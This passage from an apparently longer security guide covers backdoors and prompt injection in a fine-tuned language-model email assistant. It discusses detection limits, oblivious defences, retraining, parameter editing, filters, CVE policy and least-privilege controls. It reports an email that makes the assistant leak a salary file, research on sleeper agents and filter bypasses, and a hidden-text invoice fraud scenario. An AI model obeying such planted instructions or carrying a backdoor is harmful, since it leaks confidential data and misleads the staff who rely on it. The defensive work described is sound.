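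An analyst can't use the argument to detect a backdoor, because it depends on her already having labelled examples of the trigger, which she lacks. It also excludes attackers who change the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, and the tuning firm could have done either. Kaneko notes that every known cryptographic backdoor, including one that Andis Draguns and colleagues built for transformers in 2024, uses some means other than the labels of poisoned data.

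### Defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor

A user can sometimes avoid a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses ideas related to random self-reducibility, a property that lets one work out the answer to any question from the answers to random questions.

Suppose, for example, that the right answer for a whole number x between 0 and 100 is the remainder when 3x is divided by 101. A backdoored model gives the right answer for every number except 42, where it returns 0 instead of 25. The user wants the answer for 42 but doesn't trust the model, so she picks a random number, say 17, and asks the model about 59 (42 + 17) and 17.

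```
answer for 59:   76
answer for 17:   51
difference:      25
```

She gets the right answer without sending 42. She subtracts 101 from any sum above 100 and adds 101 to any negative difference. Each question she sends is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so the attacker can't arrange for her to send his trigger. She can repeat the procedure with other random numbers and take the most common result.

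The method depends on a property of the right answers, not of the model, so it works even if the backdoor is undetectable and the user has no access to the weights. But the right answers need a suitable structure, such as when the answer to one input is the difference between the answers to two random inputs. Nobody has found a rule of this sort for ordinary language tasks, such as replying to a customer's email.

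The 2022 paper offers a different defence, which averages a model's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input. This cancels the backdoor if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the alterations. An attacker who knows how large the alterations are can get around the defence by making a larger change.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask when a defender can recognise a trigger as it is used. In their version of the problem, the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender receives the model and one input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger.

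If the defender can learn the model's normal behaviour from examples, she can defend against the backdoor. In the example with remainders, she runs the suspect model on a few random numbers, works out the rule, and applies it to 42. Her rule gives 25 and the model gives 0, so she rejects the input. Christiano and colleagues find that defence is exactly as hard as learning when computing time is unlimited. With realistic limits, defence is strictly easier, so a defender can sometimes succeed even when she can't learn the behaviour.

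Defence is also provably impossible for classes of function rich enough to support obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can tell how it works. Large networks can represent very complicated functions, so no defence of this kind can work for every large network. As with the theorem on undetectable backdoors, an ordinary fine-tuned model may be an easier case.

### A clean scan of the example model

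The analyst runs the steps of Microsoft's scanner on the compressed model. For the last step, she writes her own measure because she is worried about stolen files rather than repeated phrases or insecure code. She puts each of the ten candidates in 24 harmless emails and counts the requests to send a document. None of the candidates increases this count.

The leaked text also supports the tuning firm's account of its training data, since many of the 510 outputs read like business letters. Two contain what look like real customers' names and order numbers. She tells the firm, which had refused to show her the training letters because they were confidential.

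To interpret the clean result, she assumes that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 of them, as it did in the fixed-output tests, a clean scan lowers the chance that this model has one to about 1 in 8,200. But if half of all backdoors are of a kind that the scanner can't find, the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,800. She has no data on that share, so she reports the result by type of backdoor instead of as one number.

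| Type of backdoor | What the clean scan shows |
|---|---|
| Fixed phrase and fixed output, planted by fine-tuning | Probably absent; the scanner found 36 of 41 in other models |
| Fixed phrase that makes the assistant send a file | Some evidence of absence; nobody has measured how well her version detects it |
| Trigger that is a subject, a style or a date | Very little |
| A few planted documents in Qwen's pre-training data | Very little; not covered by the scanner's tests |
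| Cryptographic backdoor | Nothing |

She doesn't spend more time on scanning. An outsider doesn't need a planted trigger when an ordinary email can make the assistant leak the file in 6 of 20 attempts, and both kinds of attack can use the same route through the application.

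## Repairing a flaw or limiting the damage it can do

The analyst can demonstrate one flaw in the assistant, because the specialists' message makes it leak the salary file in 6 of 20 runs. If the flaw were in ordinary code, she would follow a routine. For example, a programmer fixed the document store's cookie flaw by replacing one line. A regression test can send a forged cookie after every later change to check that the flaw stays fixed. If the store were a public product, its maker could also publish the flaw under a CVE identifier, as PyTorch did with CVE-2025-32434, so customers could look up the affected versions.

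| | The cookie flaw in code | The email flaw in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One line | No single place |
| Patch | A new line that a colleague can read | Changes to many parameters that nobody can review |
| Regression test | A forged cookie, tried once | The old message, tried hundreds of times, and new wordings |
| Public identifier | A CVE | Disputed |

The regression test takes longer for a model because its answers vary. The hostile message failed in 14 of 20 runs before any repair, so one harmless answer afterwards is weak evidence that the repair worked. By the 3/n rule, the analyst needs 300 runs without a leak to conclude that the leak rate has fallen below 1 per cent, and the result applies only to that wording of the message.

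The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers flaws that have no patch. Developers are to supply security updates "where possible" and to have other plans for when they can't. If they can't resolve a threat, they are to tell the organisations that run the system.

### Further training on the failures

The obvious repair is to train the model on the inputs it got wrong. For example, the developer of the learned access check takes its finished weights of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67 and trains only on the missing case, a stranger at the office whom the check should refuse. Each training step is again 0.3 times the slope.

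| Step | Office weight | Stranger at the office | Owner at the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.67 | admitted (0.67) | admitted (1.00) |
| 1 | 0.27 | refused (0.27) | admitted (0.60) |
| 2 | 0.11 | refused (0.11) | refused (0.44) |

One training step fixes the flaw, but the next locks owners out of their own documents. The developer can prevent the lockout by also training on the old log. The tuning firm could likewise mix hostile emails with its business letters, but it doesn't have Qwen's original training data, so it can't include an example of everything the model should keep doing.

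Training on a narrow subject can also change behaviour elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time. A repair would use good examples, so this result doesn't predict its effects, but it is a reason to test more than the behaviour the repair is meant to change.

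Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences, including retrained models, and defeated most of the 12 with adapted attacks.

Planted behaviour may also survive retraining. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that standard safety training can leave a planted backdoor in place. Later that year, in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues removed backdoors with ordinary safety training, though their models were of modest size and their triggers were news headlines from after the model's training data ended. In the 2026 experiments by Hu and colleagues, a planted behaviour survived all later clean training, whereas Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened theirs. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether retraining has removed the behaviour, weakened it or left it intact.

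### Editing selected parameters

A developer can change a few parameters directly instead of retraining the network. In the access check, lowering the office weight to 0.4 keeps the stranger out and still admits owners and administrators at the office. Trying all eight requests confirms that the check admits nobody it should refuse.

In a language model, editing methods usually target one table of weights, W, in an MLP. Let k be the list of activations that reaches the table in the faulty case, and v the output that the developer wants instead of W × k. The simplest edit is

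```
new W  =  W + (v − W × k) × kᵀ / (k · k)
```

The new table returns exactly v for k. For any other list x, its output changes by (v − W × k) × (k · x) / (k · k). The change is zero if x is at right angles to k and grows with the overlap. In the network that stored three features in two dimensions, the directions for "outsider" and "salaries" overlap by −0.5. Editing the response to "outsider" therefore shifts the response to "salaries" half as far in the opposite direction. Practical methods such as ROME (2022) adjust the formula to disturb common inputs less, but they can't avoid every overlap in a model that uses superposition.

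Researchers have mostly used these methods to correct facts. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), by Yang, Sun and colleagues, tested them under realistic conditions and found an average success rate of 38.5 per cent, against the 96.8 per cent reported in earlier work. The earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word while it was answering. When edits were made one after another, the methods failed badly by the thousandth edit.

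The email flaw is harder to edit than a wrong fact because it has no single k. The analyst came closest to an edit when she suppressed the direction for "forward", but this didn't stop every leak and also blocked harmless forwarding.

### Filtering, or choosing another model

A filter blocks suspicious inputs or outputs without changing the model's parameters. Filters trained for one well-defined subject give the best results. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained filters to block mainly information about chemical weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the filters cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. In a public challenge soon afterwards, four participants got past all eight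 levels.

The same rise would mean about four extra refusals among the company's 1,000 emails a day. Attacks would also be harder for its filter to detect, since a request for the salary file looks much like a request for the opening hours. The NCSC advises reviewing filters regularly and updating them when attackers find ways around them.

The company could also replace the model. Under the UK government's Code, operators should be able to restore a "known good state", which helps if a flaw arrived with an update. The analyst tries the hostile message on Qwen's original model, and it leaks the file in 5 of 20 runs. The tuning firm's training therefore probably didn't cause the flaw, and going back to the original wouldn't remove it. Another developer's model might resist this message but leak the file when sent a different one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term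 "universal flaws" for those that can affect many general-purpose systems at once.

### Whether a model's behaviour should get a CVE

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a voluntary international programme that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own number. Authorised organisations, many of them software makers, assign the numbers. The programme's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of "an explicit or implicit security policy".

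The rules neither admit nor exclude models as a class. An organisation must not decide on a number solely because a product uses AI. Several other rules could apply to a model:

- A vulnerability should get a number whether or not a fix exists, and an organisation that can't reach a clear decision should assign one.
- A product that somebody has modified to make it malicious, for instance with a backdoor, may count as a vulnerability.
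- A way around a detection method that is imperfect by nature usually doesn't count, which would exclude most tricks for getting past a filter.
- Flaws get separate numbers if their makers can fix them independently.

More specific guidance has come slowly. In January 2025 the programme's working group on AI was still drafting a position, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025). By October it had a draft playbook covering prompt injection and unsafe model files, and it told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications rather than in the models.

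NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE numbers to models. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to this model, so that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no, because hostile input can fool any model and the fault lies with the application that exposes the model. The company compares this to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the application is at fault. It makes one exception, for weights that somebody has deliberately poisoned, since users can identify and track such a file.

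The second test is the stronger part of this argument. Users who are told that a certain model can be fooled by email have no safe version to install. The first test is harder to apply, because nobody has specified what a language model's "intended function" is. The comparison with SQL is also incomplete, because prompts have no equivalent of the parameterised query.

Supporters of wider coverage want defenders to have one trusted place to look. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new AI vulnerability standards within frameworks such as CVE. Zafran's *No CVE No Problem* acknowledges that a classic CVE assumes a clear cause, reproducible steps, affected versions and a vendor who can fix the fault, while an AI failure may come from the weights, the retrieved data or the settings. A CVE number would be useful where versions differ. If the tuning firm's compression had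 weakened the model's protections and a later release restored them, customers would need to know which copy they had.

In practice, CVE numbers go mainly to products built around models. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract a private discussion. The record names the affected versions, and users could upgrade. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a flaw that let a single email make its assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot send out internal data. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, false statements and bypasses of its content policy from its CVE policy and directs reports of them to other channels. It also generally assigns no CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers.

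Those other channels are hard to use. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight shared reports with other organisations. *FLARE-AI* offers a common form that can send one report to several recipients. The AI Vulnerability Database, a separate catalogue with its own numbers, showed 40 public entries for 2022 and 2023, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of vendors' disclosure policies, found that where a policy addressed attacks such as data poisoning or model extraction, it accepted reports of them more than 80 per cent of the time. The policies were less consistent about flaws in AI features.

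The company's assistant won't get a CVE number, because the rules advise against assigning one to a product that was never publicly available. The tuning firm's model is public, so the analyst sends the firm the hostile message, the hash of the file and the settings.

### Limits that hold whatever the model writes

None of these repairs guarantees that the next hostile message will fail. The company can instead assume that the model will sometimes produce the worst possible reply and restrict what the application does with it. In *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, a 2023 NCSC post, Martin R recommends designing the whole system so that a fooled model can't cause a catastrophic failure, for example by adding rules on top of the model that block damaging actions even when it is prompted to take them. The NCSC's machine learning principles likewise suggest controls outside the model,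 such as if-then rules, and warn that a model can't be relied on to detect when its own errors increase.

Security engineers have long applied the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access that its task requires. Under the UK government's Code, this applies to an AI system's permissions on other systems. The assistant needs to read email and draft replies, but it doesn't need the power to send them. The analyst asks the company's programmers for these changes:

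1. A search uses the access rights of the employee who asked the question, not those of the assistant.
2. Once a confidential document has entered the prompt, the application accepts only company addresses as recipients. Anything that it saves from that session keeps the confidential label.
3. Other drafts may also go to addresses in the customer register, which only staff can edit.
4. The employee sees the recipient and the full text before approving a message. A separate program holds the mail password and sends exactly what the employee approved.

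```
allowed = staff_addresses
if not session.has_confidential:
    allowed = allowed + customer_register

if reply.asks_to_send and reply.recipient in allowed:
    draft = save(reply.recipient, reply.body)
    show_to_employee(draft)

# in the separate program that holds the mail password
if employee_approved(draft):
    send_email(draft.recipient, draft.body)
```

The approval has to come from a click in the employee's own login session. If the application accepted the words "the employee has approved this" in a reply, an outsider could put them there.

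The programmers also display replies as plain text, because an assistant can leak a file without sending any email. In the Copilot flaw, data could leave through the web address of an image that the user's software loaded automatically.

The analyst runs the verification tool on the new code, again assuming that the model can give any reply. Both properties that failed earlier now hold. A search returns only documents that the employee may open, and no text from a confidential document goes to an outside address through the application. The proof relies on correct labels, so if nobody has marked the salary file as confidential, the second rule doesn't protect it.

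| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Hidden text asks for the salary file to go to a stranger's address | Code stops it |
| An employee without access receives salary data from a search | Code stops it |
| A planted backdoor requests the same actions | Code stops it in the same way |
| The message comes from a listed supplier's hacked mailbox and asks for a confidential file | Code stops it |
| The same mailbox asks for an unlabelled price list | Only the employee can stop it |
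| A draft addresses salary data to a colleague who shouldn't see it | Only the employee can stop it |
| Hidden text makes the summary of an email false | Nothing stops it |

The last attack needs no permission. Suppose an invoice contains a hidden sentence that makes the assistant report that a supplier has changed its bank account and that the finance director has confirmed the change. The employee herself then pays the money to the outsider. The new code works correctly but doesn't prevent this, because the assistant only wrote text on a screen. Showing the original email beside the summary helps a little. A better safeguard is to require staff to confirm new bank details by telephone, using a number they already have.

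### What the limits cost

If the assistant drafts 200 emails a day and an employee takes 30 seconds to check each one, approval takes 100 minutes of staff time a day. New customers must wait until someone adds them to the register. The personnel department can no longer use the assistant to email a job applicant her own salary, because the application blocks emails to every outside address once a salary document is in the prompt.

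Approval also becomes less reliable with habit, since an employee who has approved a thousand good drafts may not read the next one closely. Under the UK government's Code, an organisation that relies on human oversight to reduce a risk must maintain and verify the technical measures that support that oversight. The company could highlight recipients outside the company on the approval screen. It could also insert a few wrong drafts each month, with sending disabled, and count how many the staff reject.

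To regain some convenience, the company can skip approval where the worst outcome is tolerable. For routine questions, staff write ten standard answers, such as the opening hours, and the model only chooses one by number. The application then sends that answer to the customer. A hostile email can make the model choose the wrong answer, but it can't make the application send any other text.

### Changes that call for a fresh analysis

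Under the UK government's Code, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test it again. They should also reassess the threats when there are new settings. How much the company's analyst has to repeat depends on what has changed.

| Change | What the analyst repeats | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New fine-tune | File and lineage checks, both kinds of testing, the backdoor scan | The proofs about the application |
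| New compression | File checks and tests on the compressed copy | The lineage of the uncompressed model; the proofs about the application |
| New chat template or company rules | Both kinds of testing | The file checks on the parameters; the proofs, if the code is the same |
| New source of text, such as a web search | The map and the hostile tests | The file checks |
| New tool, such as a calendar or payments | The map, the code rules, the proofs and the hostile tests | The file checks |

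The proofs no longer hold once the assistant gets a new tool, even if the model file stays the same. For example, if the company lets the assistant create calendar invitations, an invitation to an outside guest can include text from the salary file, and the rules for email don't apply to it.
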